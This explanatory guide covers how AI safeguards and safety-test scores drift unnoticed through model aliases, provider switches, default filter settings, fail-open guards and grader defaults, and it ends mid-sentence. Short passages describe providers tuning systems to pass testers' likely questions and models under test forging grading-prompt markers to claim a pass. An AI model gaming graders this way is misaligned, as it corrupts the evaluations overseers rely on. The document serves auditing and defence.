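# How AI safeguards and safety tests change unnoticed with the model, provider, version and default settings

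## How a safeguard or a safety test can change without notice

An AI safeguard is any component meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others, such as content filters and monitoring rules, run alongside it. Companies test safeguards before relying on them and record the results under the name of a model, filter or product. But many of these systems run on another company's computers, and that company can change the system without changing its name. The test result then describes a system that is no longer in use, and the people relying on it may have no way of noticing.

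### One request, start to finish

In an invented example, a client asks the chat assistant on a veterinary practice's website, "My dog weighs 30 kilos. How much of his sedative would be dangerous?" The question is innocent but sounds slightly sinister, so any of several safeguards might react to it.

The practice's application first puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the client never sees, in front of the question. It sends both to an endpoint, the network address and model name through which a provider sells access to a model. (The provider runs the model but may not have developed it.) The provider's router then picks the machines, and sometimes the model, that will handle the request. A hosted filter, which is a content filter run by the provider, scores the question for things like violence and self-harm and lets it through if the scores stay under a threshold.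 The model then uses its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, to turn the text into an answer or a refusal. The hosted filter may check the answer too. Finally, the practice's guard model, a separate model, labels each answer as allowed or disallowed. If the label is "disallowed", the client gets a fallback, here a line asking them to ring the surgery.

Products arrange these parts differently. Microsoft by default filters both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud. The default threshold is "medium", and customers can reconfigure the filters. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a classifier that customers call themselves. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm but blocks nothing, so the customer has to decide how their application should respond to a score of, for example, 0.6.

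The configuration includes everything that can affect the answer: weights, system prompt, filters, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and routing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out that current governance frameworks focus mostly on the model itself, while many changes after release happen in the prompts, classifiers and routing around it.

### What a safety test consists of

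A safety test has fewer parts. Someone chooses a fixed set of prompts, software called an evaluation framework sends them to the model under test and collects the answers, a grader decides whether each answer passes, and a score sums up the verdicts. Suppose the practice's contractor sends 100 harmful prompts through the assistant in March, the grader counts 93 refusals, and a refusal rate of 93% goes into the file.

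In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. They tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, a public collection that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that merely look alarming. They also tested three commercial models, but on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence on those three is thin. The grader, a small Meta model called Llama-3.1-8B, was given only the answers. All 13 models refused more readily under system prompts that told them to refuse than under prompts that told them to answer, while their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less. A refusal rate reported without its system prompt therefore leaves out one of the things that affected it.

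The grader is also a model, with its own version and often its own endpoint. A change to the grader can therefore change a score even when the system under test stays the same.

### Four changes that leave the code alone

The practice's application stores a model name and reads the provider's address from a settings file. At least four things can change the client's answer without anyone editing the application's code.

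A model's name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new targets for the name "chat-latest" on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. OpenAI is open about this and recommends other models for production use. Safeguards can change in the same way. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and warns that customers' policies built on the scores may need recalibrating. A rule like "block anything above 0.7" can become stricter or laxer even if the customer doesn't change the threshold.

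**A new version.** The provider revises a product and keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Whether a release is a new model or a new version depends mostly on what the provider calls it.

Customers can instead ask for a snapshot, a model name meant to stay fixed. This helps a good deal but does not freeze everything. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises constant weights for the life of a model ID, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour. Differences that are minor on average may still matter to a particular user. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". The study put moral questions to a model with pinned weights and found that two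 veterinary items began to draw refusals partway through.

**A new provider.** The contractor finds a cheaper host and edits one line of the settings file. The same model name may refer to a different model on the new host. According to Anthropic's documentation, the alias "opus" in Claude Code, a programming tool, selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. A customer who moves from Azure to OpenAI's own service also loses Azure's default filter. Azure returns an error when that filter blocks a request, but no error after the move shows that the filter is missing.

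**A new default.** A default is the value a tool or provider uses when the user sets none. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with "reasoning effort", roughly how long the model works before answering, set to medium by default. An application that doesn't set reasoning effort will run GPT-5.5 at medium, even if the previous model used a different default.

A model that passes a safety test with reasoning switched on may not pass it with reasoning switched off. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, making a growing share of the advice subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse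 answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested one small model with deliberately induced damage, so the result does not show that any commercial default hides a problem.

### Silence, chance and concealment

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly disclose it. By this definition, even a large change is not silent if the provider publicly discloses it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images. It kept both model names, but it announced the fix and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

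Whether a change is silent, though, depends on the person. The contractor who reads the changelog knows about such a fix, but the practice's owner, or an auditor who signed off the assistant in March, probably does not. It is more useful to call a change silent *for someone* when it reaches that person with no error, notice or new name. Changelogs also give only partial notice. Of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, eight publish a changelog and two flag safety-relevant changes in it.

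Test results also vary when nothing has changed, because models generate text partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, and found between 6.7% and 12% of prompts highly unstable across four models. If the practice's assistant refuses 93 harmful prompts in March and 91 in June, chance could easily account for the difference. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which first compares two samples of answers from the unchanged model to see how much they differ.

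Deliberate attacks are a separate matter. A user who tricks the model with clever wording changes the prompt but not the configuration. A provider could cheat by quietly substituting a cheaper model. It could also tune a new configuration to reproduce the old answers on the questions a tester is likely to ask. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls this a concealed update, but the paper's baseline case doesn't require bad intent. Staged rollouts, capacity management and well-meant safety fixes are enough to leave the same name referring to a different system from the one that was tested.

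### Names, configurations and claims

Ristea and Mavroudis start from ordinary software, which has good solutions to this problem. A security audit of a program can cite a hash, a short string computed from the program's contents. If the contents change, so does the hash, so anyone can check whether their copy is the one the auditors examined. A hosted model's name doesn't let users check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested.

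In their account, a name *resolves* to the configuration that a request sent under that name reaches. A context is the range of times, users and places over which people mean to use a claim. If every observation in the context reaches the same configuration, the resolution is *stable* over that context, and the name has referential stability there. A claim about the named system is *bound* if the resolution is stable over the whole context in which people will rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise.

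Formally, let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of names and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of configurations, with $\bot$ standing for "reaches nothing". A resolution is a mapping

$$r : \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}.$$

Write $r(i;c)$ for what the name $i$ reaches on observation $c$. Then $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$ holds when there is a single $s \in \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$ such that

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for all } c \in C,$$

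and a claim $\varphi$ about the system named $i$, for use in $C$, is bound when $\text{stable}(r,i,C)$ holds and $r(i) \neq \bot$. The extra condition is there because a retired name that always reaches nothing would otherwise count as perfectly stable.

The practice's assistant refused 93 of 100 harmful prompts in March. Suppose the provider moved the alias to another configuration on 24 May. The 93% claim is bound for use in March and April but unbound for use from March to June, because the name reached one configuration before the move and another after it. The test is the same in both cases, but the second context covers a longer period. Contexts also include users and regions, so a name can become unstable within one afternoon if the provider rolls out a change to half of its customers first.

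"The assistant refuses 93% of harmful prompts" combines two claims: that a particular configuration refused 93 of 100 harmful prompts when tested in March, and that requests sent under the assistant's name still reach that configuration. The first claim is still true, but the second stopped being true when the alias moved. The June configuration might also refuse 93 prompts, or only 60, and we can't tell which from the March test.

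The definitions leave open how much change counts. Ristea and Mavroudis say a resolution fails when a name reaches "materially different" configurations, but someone has to decide which differences are material. In February 2026, OpenAI reworked its serving software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster with unchanged weights. Whether that affected anyone's refusal rate has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the definition.

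A name can also be stable without anyone knowing that it is. The formal condition concerns what the name actually reaches, but Ristea and Mavroudis's explanation of it depends on whether a later party can recover the tested configuration, which is stricter. A provider might serve one configuration for a year and still leave outsiders unable to confirm it. None of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* lets an outsider trace an answer back to the safety evaluation of the exact snapshot that produced it, and Ristea and Mavroudis's readings of an identifying field in OpenAI's responses varied widely even under dated names. In practice, a cautious user has to treat many claims as unbound without knowing that they are.

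### Three uses that suffer

When a second team repeats a test and gets a different result, the first result may have been wrong or the two methods may differ. If the system behind a model's name can change, such a change is a third possible explanation, and the second team cannot separate it from the other two. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured the coupling between an evaluator model and the agents adapting to it. In May 2026 the measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated GPT-4o name, it was exactly zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". That may be right, but a fault in the measuring software could also produce an exact zero in every run, and the name alone is not enough to tell which happened.

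**Relying on an earlier audit.** An auditor often examines a model before its release and certifies it for the public. The certificate is useful after release only if someone can establish that the deployed system is still the audited one. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy. If no one can link the deployed system to the audited one, an auditor can re-audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use as a use of an uncertified system, but both options are expensive.

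**A test result from one provider may not hold for another, even on the same day.** Several hosts offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and some hosts quantize models, which means storing their numbers at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves this model and that Groq does not. A customer who reads a refusal rate measured on Together AI and then buys from Groq gets a model with the same name, but has no published basis for assuming it is configured the same way. The practical answer is to rerun the test on the host that will serve the clients.

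## Listing the settings and defaults that decide how a safeguard behaves

Rerunning the test on a new host shows the practice how its assistant behaves there. If the score has moved, though, the contractor still has to work out which setting moved it, and many of the candidates are settings that nobody at the practice ever chose. An inventory lists them. To make one, the contractor follows a single request from the client's keyboard to the answer on the screen and writes down every setting along the way that could change what gets through. That covers the application, the hosted filter, the model, the guard model and the software library that passes messages between them. (A safety test needs its own inventory, because evaluation frameworks have defaults too, including which model grades the answers.)

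Each row records a setting's current value, where it came from and who can change it. The value can be set in the individual request, in a configuration file or in an environment variable, which is a named value that the server passes to the programs running on it. If nobody has set it, the library's default applies if it has one, and otherwise the provider's does.

For hosted services, the inventory also has to cover settings in the customer's account. In Microsoft Foundry, the service through which Microsoft sells access to models, a "guardrail" is a named set of filter rules. Someone with the right permissions can choose a different guardrail for a model on a web page, and Microsoft applies it immediately. The change doesn't appear in the application's code or change history, so the inventory needs to record who can change each setting as well as its value.

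### Which value wins

Most software looks for a setting in a fixed series of places and uses the first value it finds. The usual order is the call, environment variables, the configuration file, the library's default, and then the provider's default. Some tools read the configuration file before environment variables, so it's worth checking the order for each tool.

A sample program in *Safety and content filters*, part of Google's cloud documentation, has a short version of this chain. To choose the region that handles its requests, the program uses the region given in the call, then an environment variable if the call gives none, and "global" if the variable is empty too. The region can affect Model Armor, a screening service Google sells. According to Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening in regions where Model Armor isn't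 available. An environment variable that few people would think of as a safety setting can therefore determine whether screening happens.

Another environment variable in the same sample sends requests to Google's cloud platform instead of its simpler Gemini API. The same threshold can give different results on the two services, because the Gemini API blocks text based on how likely it is to be harmful, while the cloud platform by default also considers how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of harm than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes something worse.

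Some settings are exceptions to the rule that the nearest value takes precedence. Google's *Configure floor settings* describes how an administrator can set organisation-level minimums for Model Armor that apply to the projects underneath. However, the administrator can choose to log offending requests without blocking them, and a project can disable the minimums it inherits. A minimum in the organisation's settings therefore doesn't establish that a given project enforces it.

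A nearer setting may replace all of a farther one or only part of it. Google's thresholds work category by category, so an application that sets a threshold for hate speech leaves the other categories at their defaults. Microsoft says the guardrail for an agent (a program in which a model can use tools) "fully overrides" the guardrail of the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no rule on violence, nothing checks for violence, however strict the model's guardrail is.

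Leaving out a setting can have different effects, even within Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes an optional block of settings called `rai_config`. The agent runs without a guardrail if the customer omits the block, but gets Microsoft's default policy if the customer includes the block without naming a policy. According to Microsoft's general overview of guardrails, however, an agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its model. Someone who had read only the overview would expect protection that a hosted agent may not have. In Microsoft's sample template for deploying a model, leaving out the filter policy selects the default, while setting it to null selects a policy called "Microsoft.Nill".

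So the contractor should check the value in force instead of deducing it. Microsoft lets customers read back the policy stored for a hosted agent, which catches typing mistakes and missing blocks. It also suggests sending a prompt that the policy should block to see whether the request fails with a content-filter error. The second check is better evidence, provided the prompt takes the same route as real clients' questions.

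The row should also spell out what a threshold does, as in "blocks medium severity and above", because "Medium" alone is easier to misread. In Microsoft's filters, a threshold of "Low" catches low-severity content and everything above it, so it blocks the most. But Microsoft's overview labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake.

### How Google's default went from "Block some" to "Off"

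What Google's filters for its Gemini models block can depend heavily on a setting that an application never specifies. The filters rate a text's probability of being harmful as negligible, low, medium or high. The "Block some" setting blocks text rated medium or high, while "Block none" and "Off" let all text past the adjustable filters.

| Date of Google's statement | Models | What an unset threshold meant |
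|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | All models on the Gemini API | Block some |
| September 2024 | New "-002" versions of Gemini 1.5 | Filters not applied |
| November 2025 | Newer stable models on the Gemini API | Block none |
| November 2025 | Other models on the Gemini API | Block some |
| June 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and later, on the cloud platform | Off |
| October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later, on the Gemini API | Off |

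The July 2024 entry comes from that month's version of Google's guide to safety settings, and the two November 2025 entries come from a later version. (In November 2025 one category, for election-related queries, had separate defaults.) The October 2026 entry comes from the current version, *Safety settings*. The behaviour in these entries may have changed before the dates given, which only show what Google had documented by then. Only the September 2024 entry is based on a dated announcement. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) wrote that Google would not apply the filters by default to the models released that day.

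For example, a developer might have built a chat application on Gemini 1.5 Flash in July 2024 without setting a threshold. When a user sends a message that Google's filter rates as medium probability for dangerous content, Google blocks it. In October 2026, the developer changes only the model name, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same message now reaches the model, and the user gets an answer unless the model refuses or one of Google's permanent protections applies. The application receives no error, and its logs may look healthier because the blocked requests have stopped.

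The developer could have avoided this by writing "block medium and above" into the code for each category in 2024. That setting would have stayed the same when the developer changed models, whereas the default depended on the model. The line would have looked redundant at the time because it only restated the default.

Google currently gives this reason for the default: "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default." It advises developers to adjust the settings only if their application consistently needs it. In 2024 Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick gave a different reason, that developers should decide what suits their use. Google now argues that most applications don't need the filter. That may well be right for many applications, but Google's guide gives no measurements to support it. The argument also relies more on the model's trained refusals, which Gupta and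 Tanwisuth found depend partly on the system prompt.

Strict filters can also harm the people an application is meant to help. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported on Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane whose platform is for trauma victims. After Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the settings for relaxing the filters apparently stopped working, and applications dealing with subjects like sexual violence broke. Because an explicit setting can fail to take effect, writing the threshold into the code doesn't replace the test prompt.

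Safety ratings can also change while the threshold stays the same. On a Google forum, a developer posting as ChrisMICDUP reported getting different safety ratings from the same code and message after moving from version 001 of Gemini 1.5 Pro to version 002. This is one person's report, but it fits what Google says about its cloud platform. The adjustable filters have no separate version numbers. Google says it doesn't update the filter for a model version it has already released, but may update it for a future one. Customers should therefore keep the same filter while they stay on one model version, but should expect to check the threshold again when they move to another.

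Some protections stay on whatever the customer does. Google always blocks content that endangers children. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for developers of phone and web applications, also lists cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the severe harms covered by protections that nobody can disable. The inventory should therefore say "adjustable filters off" instead of "off" and list the permanent protections in a separate row.

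On the cloud platform, Off stops the blocking and also stops Google from returning the safety ratings. If a company turns the filter off but has a monitoring rule that alerts staff when the rating for dangerous content is high, the rule never fires. "Block none" removes the blocks and keeps the ratings, though Google restricts who can use it on the cloud platform. The Gemini API guide of October 2026 no longer lists "Block none" among the thresholds.

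Google was slow to update its documentation after these changes. The November 2025 guide gave the new default in one paragraph but still stated in another that the filters block medium probability and above by default. The June 2026 cloud documentation gives Off as the default for recent models, but a sample further down marks "block medium and above" as the default. Anyone citing the documentation in an inventory should record which sentence they relied on and the date.

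### Microsoft's defaults depend on how the customer deploys the model

Whether a customer gets Microsoft's medium default for text depends on the model and on the type of deployment.

| What the customer deploys | Filtering if the customer does nothing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI text model, standard deployment | Blocks medium severity and above, in prompts and answers |
| Text model, serverless deployment | Blocks medium and above; the customer can switch it off for each endpoint |
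| Image model, serverless deployment | Blocks low and above |
| Open model on managed compute (preview) | None built in |
| Claude model | None built in |
| Hosted agent with no `rai_config` | No guardrail on the agent |

For the OpenAI models, Microsoft's default also checks for attempts to trick the model and for copyrighted text and code. Customers must apply for approval to turn off the harmful-content filters on models that Microsoft itself sells. But in serverless deployments, where the customer pays by usage and runs no machines, a customer can switch the filter off with a toggle, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The filter also doesn't run if the application reaches the model through any programming interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. A developer could therefore lose the filter by rewriting the application to use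 a different library, without changing any safety setting.

Managed compute, in which Microsoft runs an open model on dedicated machines, has no built-in filter during the preview, so customers have to call Microsoft's separate content-safety service themselves. Customers may end up using managed compute without deliberately choosing it, because the Foundry website picks the deployment type to suit the model. Swapping an OpenAI model for one from Hugging Face, a large public collection of models, can therefore change the deployment type and remove the filter.

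The deployment type doesn't always show whether a model has built-in filters, however. Microsoft lists Anthropic's Claude models under standard deployment, which it describes as having built-in filters. Yet on its Claude page, Microsoft says that Foundry provides no built-in content filtering for those models and tells customers to set it up themselves. The Claude page is probably right because it is more specific, and a test prompt would show whether it is. One Microsoft page lists the default threshold for OpenAI's image generators as medium, while an older page lists it as low. According to the older page, the filters check only the text for two of Meta's Llama models that accept pictures.

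An inventory needs a separate row for each deployment, because an entry such as "Azure default filter: on" could be true of one model in a customer's account and false of another.

### Guard models that the host can replace

Some companies sell a guard model as a ready-made service in which the customer chooses the rules and the company chooses the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a gateway that sits between an application and its model provider. Its Guardrails feature checks prompts and answers against 13 categories of hazard, with a separate check for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the model). For each category, the customer picks "block", "flag" or "ignore".

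According to the current version of Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Guardrails does its checking with Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. Cloudflare adds that it may update the model and will "reflect those changes within Guardrails", but that doesn't commit it to telling customers in advance or keeping the old model available. After an update, a different classifier would apply the customer's unchanged rules, as with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The inventory should name the guard model, give the date someone looked it up, and list Cloudflare under "who can change it".

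The inventory should also include what the guard model covers. Cloudflare lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard, including English, Spanish and Thai. Cloudflare leaves out one of Llama Guard's own categories, code interpreter abuse. For image generators, Cloudflare checks the text of the response, including web addresses, but not the images.

Many chat applications use streaming, which shows the answer as the model writes it, to make the assistant feel quicker. Turning it on can stop Cloudflare's gateway from blocking answers. The gateway's Guardrails feature doesn't support streaming, and what happens instead depends on the address the application calls. At one address, the gateway holds back the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. At the other, it checks the answer and logs the verdict, but the client receives the full answer regardless.

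Gateways can also drop a guardrail because of how they match rules to model names. *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for a gateway called AISIX, gives an example. A guardrail attached to the pattern "openai/*" covers a request for "openai/gpt-4o". If someone later adds "openai/gpt-4o" to the gateway as its own entry, AISIX uses the exact name instead of the pattern and runs only the guardrails attached to the new entry. AISIX also allows a guardrail to be attached to nothing, in which case it checks no traffic. The inventory therefore has to record where each guardrail applies as well as which guardrails exist.

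### What happens when the guard doesn't answer

A guard model can time out, crash or lose its connection. A system that then lets the request through *fails open*, and one that blocks the request *fails closed*. Failing open keeps the assistant running but lets some answers go unchecked, while failing closed makes the whole assistant unavailable until the guard model recovers.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application receives the model's answer with status code 200, the ordinary code for success. In Microsoft's example, the field that gives the reason the answer ended also looks normal. The only sign is an error inside the filter results, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". An application that checks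 only the status code will show the unfiltered answer to the user.

Microsoft advises customers to check for that error. An application that doesn't stream its answers can also withhold any answer that comes with the error, so that the application fails closed even though the filter fails open.

When the guard model doesn't respond, Cloudflare handles the request according to the actions the customer has chosen. If at least one category is set to "block", Cloudflare blocks the request. If the categories are set only to "flag", the request proceeds without evaluation. Changing "block" to "flag" can therefore also let requests through unevaluated, but this effect shows up only during an outage.

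The same guard can also fail differently in different products. On Google's Agent Platform, a request continues without screening when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. In Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for workplaces, administrators can choose the failure mode, and *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* gives the default as "fail closed", which means blocking requests that can't be screened. An entry of "Model Armor: enabled" would be accurate for both products but wouldn't show this difference.

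An application can ignore a filter's result even when the filter works. Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, raises an error for a filtered answer by default only when the answer is empty, according to Pydantic. If the provider returns partial text with a notice that the filter was triggered, the library passes the text on as normal output. A team that runs its own guard model should check whether its code catches errors from that model and continues with the answer. Such code makes the system fail open, even if nobody decided that it should. The inventory should also record what happens after a successful block, because some filters send the request to another model instead of refusing it.

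Failing closed is the easy choice for the veterinary practice because a client who can't get an answer can ring the surgery. A trauma-support service like Darcy's would have to think harder about that choice, since its users may have nowhere else to turn at that moment.

### A completed inventory

Suppose the practice's assistant now runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash and connects to the Gemini API through Cloudflare's gateway, with Guardrails turned on. The contractor fills in the inventory on 1 December 2026.

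| Setting | Value in force | Where it came from | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google service | Gemini API | Library default; the environment variable for the cloud platform is empty | Whoever runs the server |
| Model name | gemini-3.8-flash | Configuration file | Contractor |
| System prompt | Version of 2 November | File kept with the code | Contractor |
| Temperature | Not known | Provider default | Contractor, in the call; Google, by changing the default |
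| Google's adjustable filters | Off in all five categories | Provider default for this model | Contractor, in the call |
| Google's permanent protections | On | Built in | Google |
| Guard model | Llama Guard 3 8B | Cloudflare's choice | Cloudflare |
| Suicide and self-harm | Block, in prompts and answers | Cloudflare account | Practice manager |
| Specialised advice | Flag, in prompts and answers | Cloudflare account | Practice manager |
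| All other hazard categories | Ignore | Cloudflare account | Practice manager |
| If the guard model doesn't respond | Block the request | Follows from the self-harm rule | Practice manager, indirectly |
| Streaming | Off | The call | Contractor |
| Message after a block | "Please ring the surgery" | Application code | Contractor |

To check the self-harm row, the contractor types a prompt that the rule should block into the practice's own website and gets the message about ringing the surgery. This confirms that the rule works on the route clients use. The temperature row stays at "not known" until the contractor sets a value in the call, because a value copied from an old web page would be a guess.

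Google's adjustable filters are off, so they won't stop the question about the dog's sedative. Llama Guard might label it as specialised advice, but the practice only flags that category, so the client would still get the model's answer. If the practice wants such questions to go to a vet, it needs to change the setting for that category to "block" or rely on the system prompt, and test whichever it chooses.

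For the Google row, the contractor can write the five thresholds into the call, even if the practice decides to leave them all off. The practice's choice would then stay in place the next time the model name changes. The row about the guard model not responding needs to be discussed with the manager. Self-harm is the only category set to "block", so if the manager changes it to "flag" because of false alarms, the assistant will also start answering without any check whenever the guard model is down.

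## Fixing the model or classifier that scores a safety test

The contractor's inventory covers the practice's assistant. In the separate inventory for the safety test, the most important entry is the grader.

Suppose the contractor collects 1,000 answers from the assistant and, without the contractor knowing, 60 of them are harmful. Grader A catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 54 harmful and about 19 harmless answers, for a reported harmful rate of 7.3%. Grader B catches 70% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It flags 42 harmful and about 5 harmless answers, for a reported rate of 4.7%. If the contractor used A in March and B in June, the reported rate would fall by more than a third even though the assistant hadn't improved.

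A grader built on a language model also has instructions, sampling settings and a rule that turns the model's reply into a pass or a fail. Evaluation frameworks have defaults for all of these, so a team can change its grader without meaning to.

### How promptfoo chooses a grader

Promptfoo is an open-source evaluation framework. If the user doesn't name a grader, it picks one based on the credentials it finds in the environment, as promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* explains. Credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Mistral and Azure OpenAI can each lead to a different default. If the contractor's laptop has only an Anthropic key and the practice's server has only an OpenAI key, the two machines may run the same test file with different graders. Updating promptfoo can also change the grader. The built-in OpenAI grader is now GPT-6 Sol, so any copy of promptfoo older than that model must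 use a different default. The contractor can avoid both problems by naming the grader with the `--grader` option on the command line or under `defaultTest.options.provider` in the test file.

The similar-looking setting `defaultTest.provider` fixes the model under test, but promptfoo also uses that model for most of its checks on written answers if nobody has named a grader. In one example in the documentation, GPT-4.1 writes the answers and then grades them. A model that writes a harmful answer may also pass it when grading. And when the contractor moves to a new model, the grader changes too, so a change in the score could come from the new answers or the new grading. Naming the grader under `defaultTest.options.provider` prevents this in ordinary tests.

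In red-team runs, where promptfoo generates hostile prompts and sends them to the application, that setting may not be enough. Promptfoo checks `defaultTest.provider` first in these runs, so if that setting names the model under test, that model becomes the grader even when `defaultTest.options.provider` names another. Promptfoo advises users to name the model under test in the top-level `providers` list and keep `defaultTest.options.provider` for the grader, which works for both kinds of run.

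It's unclear what `redteam.provider` controls, because three pages of Promptfoo's documentation describe it differently. *About the Grader* says it controls both the attacks and the grading, *Configuring Inference* says it controls the grading but not the attacks, and *Red team Configuration* lists it as the model that generates the attacks. A contractor who changes this setting to get a different grader may also get different attacks, and the two runs would no longer be comparable. The usual command, `promptfoo redteam run`, generates the attacks and then runs them. It is safer to run `promptfoo redteam generate` once, keep the resulting file, and reuse it with `promptfoo redteam eval`.

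In red-team runs, the grader also receives the "purpose", which is the user's description of the application. Promptfoo recommends making it more detailed to reduce wrong verdicts. That's sensible, but every edit changes the grader's instructions, so the contractor should keep a dated copy of each version.

The rule for passing also has a default. Promptfoo's general-purpose grader, `llm-rubric`, can return a verdict, a score or both. If it returns only a score and the user has set no threshold, any score above zero passes, so an answer that scores 0.2 for being partly safe passes just as a perfect one does. With `threshold: 1`, only a full score passes.

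The built-in OpenAI grader reasons before it replies, and promptfoo sends it no temperature. Controlling the sampling requires configuring a grader with reasoning off and a temperature of 0. If a check in the test file names its own grader in short form, that name overrides the configured grader and the temperature setting is lost. The contractor should delete the short name or repeat the full configuration in that check.

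### How Inspect chooses a grader

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect's standard graders use the model that the test's code passes to them or, failing that, the model the user has given the role of "grader". If neither is set, the model under test grades its own answers. A typo in the role's name could cause this. Writing the role as `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` makes Inspect stop with an error instead. Inspect's changelog dates this option to 16 August 2026, so older tests won't have it unless someone has added it.

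By default, the grader uses its provider's sampling settings, often a temperature of about 1 and no fixed random seed, so a borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in the next. To reduce this variation, the contractor can set up the grader with Inspect's `get_model()` function and a temperature of 0. For GPT-6 Luna, the contractor also has to set `reasoning_effort="none"`, because Inspect omits the temperature setting when an OpenAI model is reasoning. Even at 0, some graders still grade the same answer differently from run to run. UK AISI suggests grading several times and checking how much the grades vary. Switching off reasoning could also make the grader less accurate, even if its grades are more consistent, so it's worth checking both versions against some human labels.

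Inspect's default grading prompt has changed too. The prompt puts markers around the answer to show the grader where it begins and ends. A model under test could write a fake end marker followed by a note that the answer deserves a pass. Inspect now puts a new random code in the markers for every grading request. It creates the code after the model has answered, so a fake marker can't contain it.

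This protection is useful, but it makes the grading prompt different every time, so scoring a saved log again may not reproduce the original grades. The default prompt is also about 150 tokens (word fragments) longer than it used to be. A team can keep the prompt constant by writing its own template without the code and leaving the `include_history` option off. For a safety test, though, the attacks the code guards against matter, so it's usually better to keep the code, stay on one version of Inspect and save every verdict.

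Newer versions of Inspect also count some verdicts differently. Since 16 August, if the grader's final verdict is a letter that its instructions didn't offer, Inspect leaves the answer unscored. Previously it could use a valid letter from earlier in the grader's reasoning. Since 2 September, a panel of graders has needed a strict majority to score an answer, so a tie also leaves it unscored. Setting `reducer="mode"` restores the old rule for panels. Unscored answers don't count toward the total. Suppose a panel passes 93 of 100 answers under the old rule, and four of the seven failures were ties. Under the new rule, the pass rate is 93 out of 96, or about 97%. The contractor should report the number of unscored answers next to the pass rate.

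Inspect's changelog also records a fix on 29 September for a grading bug. When someone ran one test on several models with the setting `model_role=None`, Inspect could use the wrong model as the grader. Anyone who made such a comparison with an earlier version should score the answers again.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

If the contractor knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can recover the true rate. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. Grader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Call these $s$ and $c$, and let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful answers. The reported rate $p$ consists of the harmful answers that the grader catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

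$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

In words, subtract the false-positive rate from the reported rate, then divide by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a paper from 1978. For the two graders it gives

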